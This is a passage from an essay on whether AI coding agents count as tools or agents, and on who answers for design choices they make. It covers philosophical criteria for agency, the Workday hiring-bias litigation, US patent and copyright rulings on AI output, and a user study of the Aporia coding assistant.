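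Epstein and colleagues accept this limit and call their findings "not straightforwardly prescriptive". Stuart and Kneer give public opinion more weight. They argue that blame is a social practice, so widespread blame of machines would eventually matter morally and legally, even if it began as a mistake. That is plausible for what people expect of users, but a coding agent would still have no money to compensate anyone, however many people blamed it.

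Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, separates the question of what produced a fault from the question of who should answer for it, which vignettes easily conflate. He imagines a language model that puts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. A developer approves the change without reading it closely, and a student cannot enrol. The model produced the faulty expression regardless of the developer's review, but that doesn't determine who should answer for the failure.

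### Who gains from each wording

Calling an AI system an agent shifts both blame for failures and credit for successes away from its user. Obvious told reporters that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art". The art experiment's results suggest that this should have moved credit from Obvious towards people like Barrat, but Barrat did not benefit, because the money went to whoever owned the picture.

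Calling the product a tool keeps responsibility with the user, as the terms of AI coding products already do, while calling it an agent brings the provider both more credit and more blame. A provider would therefore benefit most from calling the product an agent in its advertising and a tool in its contracts.

A company that runs its own system can also defend itself by describing the system as an agent. Lima and colleagues cite Facebook, which blamed its algorithm for creating antisemitic categories for advertisers. Some scholars call it "agency laundering" when designers distance themselves from a choice by attributing it to the software. An injured person has the least to gain from the agent description, because any fault that a jury would like to assign to the machine has to go to someone else, possibly the injured person herself.

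## What separates a tool from an agent in philosophy?

People blame a user less when they read that a system chose the harmful step, but that description can justify blaming the user less only if it is accurate. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for when a system is an agent. They disagree partly because they use the word "agent" for different purposes.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a low bar on purpose. They want to discuss the good and harm that software does without first having to settle whether it has feelings or free will. For them, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

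- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A doorbell is interactive because it rings when someone presses it. A clock is autonomous in the thin sense that its hands move without anyone acting on it. A spam filter that learns from the messages its owner deletes is adaptable, because it may let an email through today and block the same email next month.

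Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who watches only the conversation with a coding agent sees it work for several minutes without a prompt and change its approach after a correction, so at that level it is an agent. An engineer who looks at the model's weights sees that they stay the same throughout the conversation, and that a fixed procedure computes each output from the conversation so far. The system is not an agent at this level because it does not adapt.

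*Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on this method, finds difficulties with all three properties and observes that a moral agent, on this account, is essentially a system viewed at one particular level of abstraction. This is a serious weakness in disputes about responsibility, because a user could choose a level at which the product is an agent, while the provider could choose one at which it is a mechanism.

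Floridi and Sanders define moral goodness in a similarly mechanical way. People set a threshold on something they can observe, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For the conference page, the threshold could be that no author receives a reviewer's name. An agent that leaked a name would be accountable, as the source of a harm that people have to assess and correct, but this would not make it responsible. The provider could retrain it without blaming it, much as an owner restrains a dog that bites. This threshold would catch a slip such as a leaked name, but not a design decision such as the type of blind review, because nobody had set a threshold for that.

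The three properties also don't show how much a system decides. A heating controller that learns when a family gets up has all three but decides very little, while a program that never learns and stops after one answer could set a conference's review policy.

### Intentions that come from people

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, keeps the traditional standard, under which behaviour counts as an action only if it meets five conditions:

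1. There is an agent with mental states, such as beliefs and desires, which include an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause this outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can harm or help.

Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, a computer's internal state can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine and harms a patient. Her objection concerns the first. She imagines two men with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. One shoots her, and the other does not. They differ because only the first man formed an intention to act, and he formed it freely.

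Johnson thinks an unpredictable neural network does not pass this test, because nobody can know whether its unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. But she also calls human freedom "mysterious", so her standard depends on something that nobody can inspect in people either. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism would reject this part of her argument.

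Johnson calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents. She doesn't consider them morally neutral, because designers build them to respond to inputs in certain ways and people use them for their own purposes. She holds that the designer, the system and the user all contribute to what happens. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

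Johnson extends this to a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Johnson's example suggests that the designer would still be responsible, since the program learns only as someone programmed it to learn. If the program's designer and user can't predict what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's computers and should be careful.

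This is a good reason not to let providers and users blame the software, but it explains less about design decisions. The landmine's designer meant it to explode under whoever stepped on it, whereas an agent may build conference pages that show authors' names to reviewers without anyone at the provider having intended that. The intentions of the provider and the organiser explain why the agent made a choice about access, but not why it chose to show the names.

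### Agents under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, divides agency into grades. An agent of the lowest grade pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings, like a robot that roams a room and puts objects of a certain shape into a bucket. A more advanced agent pursues its goal within rules, as a footballer does, and may also act under an authority who can step in, such as a referee. Nyholm's highest grade is responsible agency, which requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change one's actions in response.

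A self-driving car pursues a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or update it, but it cannot discuss its reasons. Nyholm concludes that it is an agent that collaborates with people and does not act on its own. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The two are working together even if the child does most of the raking. If an adult brings a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, the adult is responsible.

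It can be harder to say who is responsible for a car. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus that year, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm thinks each answer can be right, depending on whether the driver or the engineers are supervising the car. He finds it much harder to assign responsibility when a customer owns the car and its maker keeps updating it, because the customer then sets the goal while the company determines how the car pursues it.

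He does not settle that case but suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. For the conference page, these questions point in different directions:

- **Supervising and stopping:** the organiser was in charge of the agent and could have rejected its plan.
- **Preferences:** the agent followed the organiser's wish for access control, but single-blind review was not his preference, and perhaps not the provider's either.
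- **Observing:** the organiser saw the plan, while the provider could see whether the agent made the same choice for many users.
- **Understanding:** the provider knew more about how the model works.

In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, De Jong (2019) accepts that Nyholm may be right that self-driving cars don't act independently of people. But she thinks worries about responsibility gaps are still justified when several people are involved and have no obvious shared project. An organiser and a provider who have never met are an example.

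Nyholm's division between ends and means is also less useful in design than in driving. A car's choice of lane rarely changes the purpose of the trip. Single-blind review looks like a means of controlling access, but it also affects how fair the reviewing will be, which the organiser cares about as an end.

### The comparison with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) approaches the question through companies, courts and states. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as a single actor that pursues profit. List argues that if we can't explain the behaviour without this assumption, we have a provisional reason to think the firm really is an agent, distinct from its members.

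List defines an intentional agent as something with states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some will go to the kitchen. An observer can look for such states in a machine with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which checks whether treating the machine as if it had beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. Dennett holds that passing this test is what makes something an agent, while List thinks it is only good evidence of agency.

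A coding agent does well on the philosophical test for agency, because when it runs a failing software test, edits a file and runs the software test again, the easiest explanation is that it has the goal of making the software test pass. By contrast, GCC's optimisation rules are enough to explain why it deleted the null check in the Linux kernel, without attributing beliefs or goals to it. List suggests that some systems with limited capacities are best seen as "advanced tools". He is more concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions and operate fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings.

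List also uses companies to argue that a non-human agent might bear responsibility. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Holding the company responsible would have helped, and List thinks that AI systems could also be responsible under certain conditions. People would share responsibility for a system's actions only if they had knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. List compares the designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

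Comparing software with companies gives more reason to think that software can be an agent than to think that punishing it would be useful. A fine takes money from a company and gives the people who run it a reason to change its procedures. List acknowledges that companies consist of people, whereas people only make and operate AI systems, and he infers that AI systems can be even more autonomous than companies. But this difference also means that no one inside an AI system would feel a fine.

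List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had engineered them to be moral agents or someone had agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (Da Silva, 2022) replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Discretion over open choices

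These criteria all classify a whole system, but responsibility for a design decision depends on what the system did in a particular case. Leibo and colleagues propose that we stop looking for the essence of personhood and ask which obligations are useful to assign to which AI systems in which contexts. This approach is sensible for legal status, but an author whose name a reviewer saw will still want to know who chose single-blind review, and she can't learn that from a decision about legal status.

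Under one possible criterion for design work, a system has more discretion over a choice when its instructions leave more of importance undecided, when people settle less of that themselves, and when the system's selection depends more on reasons for and against the options.

The number of options a request leaves open is a poor guide to how much the choice matters. A coding agent can name a variable in thousands of ways, none of which affects the conference, while there are only two or three common kinds of blind review, and the difference matters a great deal to authors. People can disagree about which choices matter, and sometimes a choice's importance becomes clear only after someone has been harmed. The people affected should therefore have a say in which choices matter, as well as the person who wrote the request.

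Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends partly on who settled the question its user left open. A spreadsheet that turns the entry "3-4" into a date settles such a question, but a person at the software company wrote that rule. Likewise, if a provider had instructed its agent to use single-blind review whenever a request didn't specify the type of review, the provider would have made the choice. The case is less clear if training gave the model this tendency without anyone intending it. A provider that discovered the tendency and kept it would have adopted the choice, but until then it is more accurate to say that the system made it.

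A system can also leave a choice to its user. Calderonio contrasts an ordinary algorithm, which halts when a car part is missing, with an AI system, which adapts and continues. A coding agent that stopped to ask which kind of blind review the organiser wanted would be just as sophisticated as one that continued without asking, but it would exercise less discretion.

One test is whether the system weighed reasons. A program that picks the review policy at random does not. Nyholm points out that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm, even though he could not predict it. He chose to rely on chance. Using a system that does weigh reasons is closer to delegating the decision.

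An agent's explanation is weak evidence that it weighed reasons, because models can give reasons that did not produce their answers. A better test is to change the facts. The organiser could add to his request that junior authors have complained of bias, and see whether the agent switches to double-blind review. He could then change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the logo, and check whether the choice stays the same. An agent that passed many such tests would be weighing reasons in a functional sense, whether or not it had the mental states that Johnson requires.

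Even a user who states all his goals leaves something open. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much and think they have a 50% chance of getting in. Suppose they value it at 3, the mediocre one at 1 and missing dinner at 0. The expected value of trying the fashionable restaurant is

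0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5,

which is more than 1. Nate tries his luck, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she would rather be safe. They agree about values and probabilities and differ only in their attitude to risk. An AI assistant that knew only their values and probabilities would have to supply that attitude itself.

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider designing such an assistant either as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk or as an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude its developers set or tightly limit. In both designs, a person determines part of the choice. A coding agent may have no such guidance when it picks a fast but unproven database for someone who never mentioned risk.

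Discretion therefore comes in degrees and varies from one decision to the next. If the organiser tells the coding agent to hide reviewers' names from authors, and the agent then decides for itself whether reviewers can see authors' names, it is a tool for the first choice but not the second. If he had answered the second question in a table beforehand, the agent would have been a tool for both. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court considered the related question of whether employers had delegated part of their hiring to a vendor's software.

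### Four systems compared

The table applies each criterion to a spreadsheet that totals a budget, a compiler, a code completion tool that suggests a few lines as a programmer types, and a coding agent.

| Criterion | Spreadsheet | Compiler | Code completion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: is it interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | No | No, its rules stay fixed | Usually not, since it waits for typing | Yes, if one looks at a whole conversation |
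| Johnson: does it freely form intentions? | No | No | No | No |
| Nyholm: does it pursue goals under supervision? | No | Borderline | Borderline | Yes |
| List: does it act on its own representations and goals? | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |
| Discretion: does it close open choices that matter? | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if nobody reads its suggestions | Often |

Johnson's test gives the same result for all software because it requires free intention, which she thinks no computer has. Her disagreement with Floridi and Sanders about the coding agent is largely verbal. They call it an agent and she does not, but they don't think being an agent makes it responsible.

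The compiler is harder to classify on Nyholm's account. It builds a representation of the program and works towards fast code within strict rules, which sounds like one of his lower grades of agency, but it does not respond to changing surroundings as his bucket robot does. List could treat the compiler as an advanced tool because its rules explain its behaviour well enough, although it still has a little discretion when the source has undefined behaviour.

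Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent depends on more than its model. A company could use the same model to suggest lines of code and to run a coding agent. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it makes the choice herself, but if she accepts suggestions unread, the tool has in effect made it. The amount of discretion a system has depends on how the product works and how people use it, so a provider can change that amount without changing the model.

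### Measuring who leads the work

A company that uses AI in its own research could have a rater record whether a person or the AI system led each task, then calculate the share that the system led. This measure would fit Nyholm's picture of collaboration, because a system could lead a task while people supervised it and kept the power to stop it.

The measure would be useful because it would rate the work rather than the product, so the same model could count as leading some tasks and assisting with others. If the company used its own models as raters, they might share blind spots with the model whose work they rated, or apply a different standard for leading than a human researcher would. Researchers could check for these problems by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

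A model's share of the work is also different from its share of the important decisions. A model could lead a hundred routine experiments and make few important decisions, or assist with one project and choose the method its result depends on. To measure a model's discretion, a company would have to list the consequential choices in each project and record who made them.

### Deciding and being to blame

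A system that makes a decision cannot necessarily be blamed for it. In List's terms, being an intentional agent is not enough to be a moral agent. In Nyholm's robbery example, the child may decide where to point the gun, but the adult is still responsible.

Nyholm's highest grade of agency is harder to rule out for coding agents than it was for the self-driving cars of 2016. Unlike those cars, a coding agent can discuss its decisions. If a user complains about single-blind review, for example, it can defend the choice or rewrite the page. But Nyholm's definition also requires that the agent understand the criticism and respond on the basis of principles, and a fluent reply doesn't establish either. He adds that responsible agents owe each other justifications as rough equals and can hold their positions when challenged. A coding agent that drops any position as soon as its user objects doesn't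 meet this condition, because it is still deferring to a supervisor.

Software is not a fair target of blame, but it doesn't follow that a person made every choice it produced. The organiser, for example, never made the decision about blind review. He can still be answerable for it, but only because of something he did or failed to do, such as skimming the plan or handing over a choice he should have kept.

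## How do courts and patent and copyright offices decide whether software made the choice?

American law has several tests for whether a person or software made a choice, and they can produce different results for the same system. In discrimination law, courts consider whether an employer delegated part of its hiring, because that affects whom a rejected applicant can sue. Patent examiners look for a person who formed the complete idea of an invention, since only people can be inventors. Copyright officials look for a person who determined how a work looks or reads, since copyright protects only what a human author expressed. None of these tests depends on whether the software is an agent in the philosophical sense.

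### Delegated function

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He says they all rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The federal laws he relied on apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a third party can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring. Agency law more often holds the principal liable for what the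 agent did, but under this ruling the agent can be liable too.

Mobley's complaint met the test because it described software that took part in deciding by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. An email provider whose program only delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

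How the vendor carries out the function makes no difference. Lin relied on an older case, *Spirt*. In that case, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The appeals court held the company liable as an agent without considering whether people or machines did the calculations. Lin thought it would be absurd if the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same thing.

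Lin also gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers using it don't know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable for it without agency liability.

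That case resembles an unnoticed design decision, except that the vendor knows about it. When the vendor doesn't know either, a claim of intentional discrimination fails against both. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. But she let his disparate impact claims continue. These concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, and they don't require intent. A vendor could therefore be liable for a criterion that its software learned from data and that nobody at the company chose.

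At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin did not find that Workday's software had rejected anyone or treated anyone unfairly. The potential agent is Workday the company, not its software. When Lin wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent", she was rejecting a legal distinction between vendors that use software and vendors that use staff.

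A computer program cannot be an agent under ordinary agency law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. This is a better argument for holding the conference organiser responsible than the claim that the coding agent is his legal agent, but it assumes that an unrequested choice is like a malfunction.

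### The control problem

Workday may not fit the common-law definition of an agent, which is someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's proprietary scoring rules or supervise the screening as it happens, so Workday looks more like an independent business.

Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, replies that a principal must have a right of control but need not exercise it. Under the Restatement, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement, as with a client's lawyer. Employers who use Workday can end the contract, switch features off, change their settings, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations. They hand over only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and finds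 it implicit in Lin's order.

The comparison with professional judgement is convincing, but the list of powers is weaker evidence of agency than Chang needs. Customers can cancel almost any online service and change its settings. Spreadsheet users can do both, yet the vendor is not their agent. Under the Restatement, a principal should also be able to give an agent further instructions once the work has begun. It would help to know whether Workday has to follow an employer's instructions about how to score applicants, which depends on its contracts and how the software works.

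Lin's order uses control for a different purpose. An earlier appeals court decision, *Miller*, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws, partly because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly correct the supervisor. Lin replied that no one had alleged that employers controlled Workday that tightly, so making it liable would not be redundant. Chang's theory and Lin's reply are compatible, but they apply together only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the employer has enough control to be a principal but not enough to make the vendor's liability redundant.

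Chang bases the theory on common law partly to protect it from changes in government policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. But the statute still uses the word "agent" without defining it, and the Supreme Court presumes that undefined words like this keep their common-law meaning. Chang adds that a federal judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all reached the same view. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lawyers are advocates and, as Chang says, the California rules closely track the judge's reasoning.

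### When a person has the final say

Many hiring systems only make recommendations. Chang proposes to judge them by "decisional weight", or how much the vendor's output determines who advances. This ranges from none, for a vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them, to a great deal, for one whose software rejects people before anyone reads their files. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters may reject its recommendations but almost never do, though not if they treat a recommendation as one consideration among several.

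Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took a similar view in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday denied that it recommended candidates, but its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, so Workday could not defeat the claim simply by showing that its software never rejected anyone automatically.

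Chang gives two cases that fall outside the test. In the first, an employer downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers. The model's publisher hasn't agreed to do anything on the employer's behalf, so the publisher isn't an agent. In the second, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a man, and the journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. The journalist had chosen the prompt and judged the answer himself, so on Chang's account he had kept the decision.

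This test is close to the idea of discretion over open choices, because it depends on how people use a product as well as on what the product does. If recruiters stop reading applications and just follow the scores, a vendor could become an agent without changing its software. A careful vendor would therefore check how often its customers depart from the scores.

### The Workday case since 2024

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 she largely refused to dismiss an amended complaint that added claims under California law, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). That complaint alleges that the software relies on indicators such as employment gaps, which can count against people who have been ill. In September the applicants asked her to certify much larger classes covering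 race, sex, age and disability.

Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software discriminated.

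The argument about individual jobs is somewhat persuasive. The question of whether a scoring system disadvantages older applicants may have the same answer for everyone it scored, as Lin found when she allowed the age group. But whether an employer delegated its decision to that system may differ from job to job, because one recruiter might follow the scores while another ignores them. The comparison between employers is harder to assess. It could mean that the feature made no difference, but applicants' declarations are not a controlled comparison, and qualified people can be rejected for many reasons.

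### Conception

In patent law, the answer depends on who conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the same standard whether or not the inventor used AI. An inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A "general goal or research plan" is not enough. The inventor must be able to describe the idea precisely, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could put it into practice without extensive research or experiment.

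In the guidance, the USPTO calls AI systems instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" but still classes them as tools. This label means only that the USPTO will not accept the system as an inventor. A tool in this sense can still settle an important question that its user left open, so the label doesn't show who made a design decision. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had already held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that inventors must be natural persons. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system as the inventor in two patent applications.

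The new guidance replaces a version from February 2024, which had borrowed a test for joint inventors from a case called *Pannu*. Each joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

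The USPTO's 2024 guidance applied the *Pannu* factors to a person working with an AI system, so a significant contribution could be enough to make that person an inventor. The current guidance applies the factors only among people. Someone working alone with an AI system must have conceived the invention under the traditional standard. If several people worked with the system, the factors determine which of them were joint inventors. The guidance also covers design patents, which protect the ornamental appearance of a product.

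### If nobody had the complete idea

Single-blind review is too old to patent. But suppose the organiser wants to detect when a reviewer and an author have worked together, without revealing either name to anyone, and has no idea how to do it. He asks his coding agent, which devises a new cryptographic method that works.

The organiser can't name the agent as the inventor, because the USPTO tells its examiners to reject any application that does. The provider's engineers don't qualify either, because they built the model but didn't conceive the method. If the organiser didn't conceive it either, calling the agent his instrument doesn't make him the inventor, so the invention has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it. He might still obtain a patent by naming himself, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named are the real inventors. But his declaration would be false,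 and a competitor could later challenge the patent on that ground.

The organiser could object that he read the agent's explanation and now understands the method completely, so the whole idea is in his mind. The guidance gives him some support, since it quotes case law that lets inventors use the "services, ideas, and aid of others". However, that language describes help given to someone who conceives the invention. A person who learns a complete invention from a colleague has not invented it, however well he understands it, and it would be odd if learning it from a machine were different.

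The guidance applies this reasoning to plants. A person who finds a new plant, sees that it is unique and reproduces it has not invented it unless she also contributed to its creation. The 2024 version went further and said that someone who merely recognises and appreciates an AI system's output is not necessarily an inventor. The USPTO withdrew that statement with the rest of the document and put nothing as specific in its place. Requiring more than recognition fits the rule that an inventor must form the idea, but applicants can now argue more easily that recognition is enough.

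### Control over expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. Thaler tested copyright law too, by naming a machine as the author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an AI system can't be the author of a work it generated without human contribution. The law firm Munck Wilson points out that the decision left open how much a person has to contribute.

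In its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of generally available systems enough control to make them authors of the output. One of its examples is a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system supplied them. The system also added a human hand holding the newspaper, though the prompt did not mention one.

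The Copyright Office does not think that revising a prompt many times gives the user authorship of the output, because the user still only accepts or rejects what the system produces. It allows copyright in human work that remains recognisable in the output, such as the user's own drawing, and in a person's creative editing or arrangement of the output. It says its conclusion about prompts could change if later systems give users much finer control.

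*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests this position. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, by generating an image with Midjourney and then editing it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that he said he entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. The Copyright Office's Review Board found that AI had generated more than a trivial part of the picture and required him to disclaim that part. He declined, so the Office refused to register the work, and he sued.

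Allen argues that the Copyright Office holds AI users to a standard it has never applied to photographers, whose cameras can produce unexpected results. The government replies, in the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the dispute, that his prompts were ideas given to a system that made its own expressive choices. Brooks (2026) adds in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that the Office does not accept time and effort as a substitute for human creation. Allen could still have registered his own edits.

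The comparison with a camera is better than the Office allows, though it isn't enough to win Allen's case. A street photographer may take a hundred pictures, keep one and own the copyright in it without having arranged the people in it. Allen also chose from a large number of results. But the photographer's choices of where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button fixed much of what the picture shows, while the same prompt could have given Allen many different pictures. The difference is one of degree, and a court will have to decide how much control is enough. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides have asked for judgment without a trial and that the case was still pending in late November 2026.

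### The conference system under each test

The single-blind page does not involve delegated hiring, because reviewing a paper is not employing its author. The delegated-function test becomes relevant if the learned society also seeks a paid journal editor and lets an AI provider's online system screen the applicants.

| Test | What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated function | The provider's system rejects applicants for the editor's job before anyone at the society reads their files | The provider may be the society's agent, and both may be liable |
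| Conception | The system devises a new way to detect conflicts of interest from a request that states only the goal | There is no inventor unless a person formed the complete idea |
| Control over expression | The system writes the conference page's code and wording from a short request | Nobody has copyright in the generated parts, but the organiser may have it in what he wrote or edited |

Copyright law does not protect the choice of single-blind review, because it is a way of running a conference. That would be true even if the organiser had considered the choice carefully. He may not own much of the code either. The provider's terms may transfer its rights in the code to him, but if no human author determined the expression, there may be no copyright to transfer.

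The delegated-function test is harder to apply when a coding agent writes a screening program and the society runs it. Suppose the agent adds a rule that lowers the scores of applicants with employment gaps, and nobody at the society notices. The provider's product chose the criterion, as in Lin's account of software that does more than apply an employer's rules. Her remark about *Spirt* also suggests that a company can't escape liability by selling a discriminatory system instead of operating one. But the society asked the provider only for software and never handed over applications. The finished program might contain no AI model at all, which makes the provider resemble the publisher in Chang's case of a downloaded model. The provider is probably not the society's agent, though a court could disagree if the provider had marketed the product for hiring.

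Under discrimination law, the society, as the employer, can be liable if the rule falls more heavily on people with disabilities without adequate justification, even though nobody there chose the rule. A court can reach this result without first deciding whether the society or the software made the design decision.

### Different purposes and conflicting facts

A drug company might use one provider's AI system both to look for new compounds and to screen job applicants for its laboratories. The USPTO would therefore treat the system as comparable to laboratory equipment in a patent application, while a court might treat the provider as the company's agent in a hiring discrimination case.

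The patent rule and the hiring rule conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the program and the second concerns the provider. Neither treats the program as a legal person. The rules also serve different purposes. Patents encourage people to invent things and to publish how they work. A program doesn't need that encouragement, and other people can use an invention that has no inventor once it is public, so the lack of an inventor is usually tolerable. An applicant whom software unlawfully rejected has lost a chance at a job, and she would have no remedy if the employer and the vendor could each avoid liability by pointing to the other.

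Purpose explains less well why patent and copyright law differ. In *Allen*, the government describes a system that made its own expressive choices. The USPTO describes systems that may generate ideas but remain a human inventor's tools. The two offices agree that software gets no rights, and each could reach its result without deciding whether the system chose anything. The Copyright Office needs to know only what Allen determined, and the USPTO only what the inventor conceived. Their descriptions of the software are best read as shorthand for those findings.

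A company also should not give conflicting accounts of the same event, even for different purposes. For example, it should not tell the USPTO that its engineer conceived a safety mechanism and then tell an injured customer that the AI system came up with it. The organiser, however, can truthfully say that he wrote the page's welcome message and that the agent chose single-blind review, because those are different choices. A record of who made each choice would help in both patent and liability cases and make it harder for a company to change its story.

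Prompts can give the organiser too little control to be the author of the page but enough to be blamed for it. Authorship requires him to have determined the details of the expression, while the control condition for blame requires only that he could have influenced the outcome. Users might still cite the copyright rule to avoid blame, but they would be confusing these two amounts of control.

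## Can users answer for design choices they never noticed?

A user can control a design choice enough to be blamed for it without knowing that the choice existed. The user owes an explanation to the people it affects, but whether the user can give a good one depends on what he or she could have found out with reasonable effort. Recent studies measure how accurately programmers can describe what an agent built for them and how much of the code anyone reviews.

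### What programmers think they built

Kasibatla and colleagues invented the story of the conference organiser to introduce Aporia, a coding assistant that asks its user to make design decisions before it writes any code. They call this "decision-oriented programming". The user types a goal, such as adding access control, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions, five at a time, each with reasons for either answer and links to the relevant code. It keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes a set of tests for each one. When the user is satisfied, Aporia changes the program and runs the tests.

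In one story about Aporia, the tool asks an organiser whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. This reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' identities from reviewers, which Aporia had not asked about, and he gets double-blind review. A question can therefore help a user notice a related choice, provided he already has a view about it.

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers, who each spent 25 minutes on each of two open-ended tasks in a conference management program. One task was to add access control to the page for each paper, and the other was to make a form suggest suitable reviewers. Each programmer used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the other. Claude Code typically presents a written plan and only sometimes asks questions. Both assistants ran on the same model, and the researchers varied the order of the assistants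 and the tasks.

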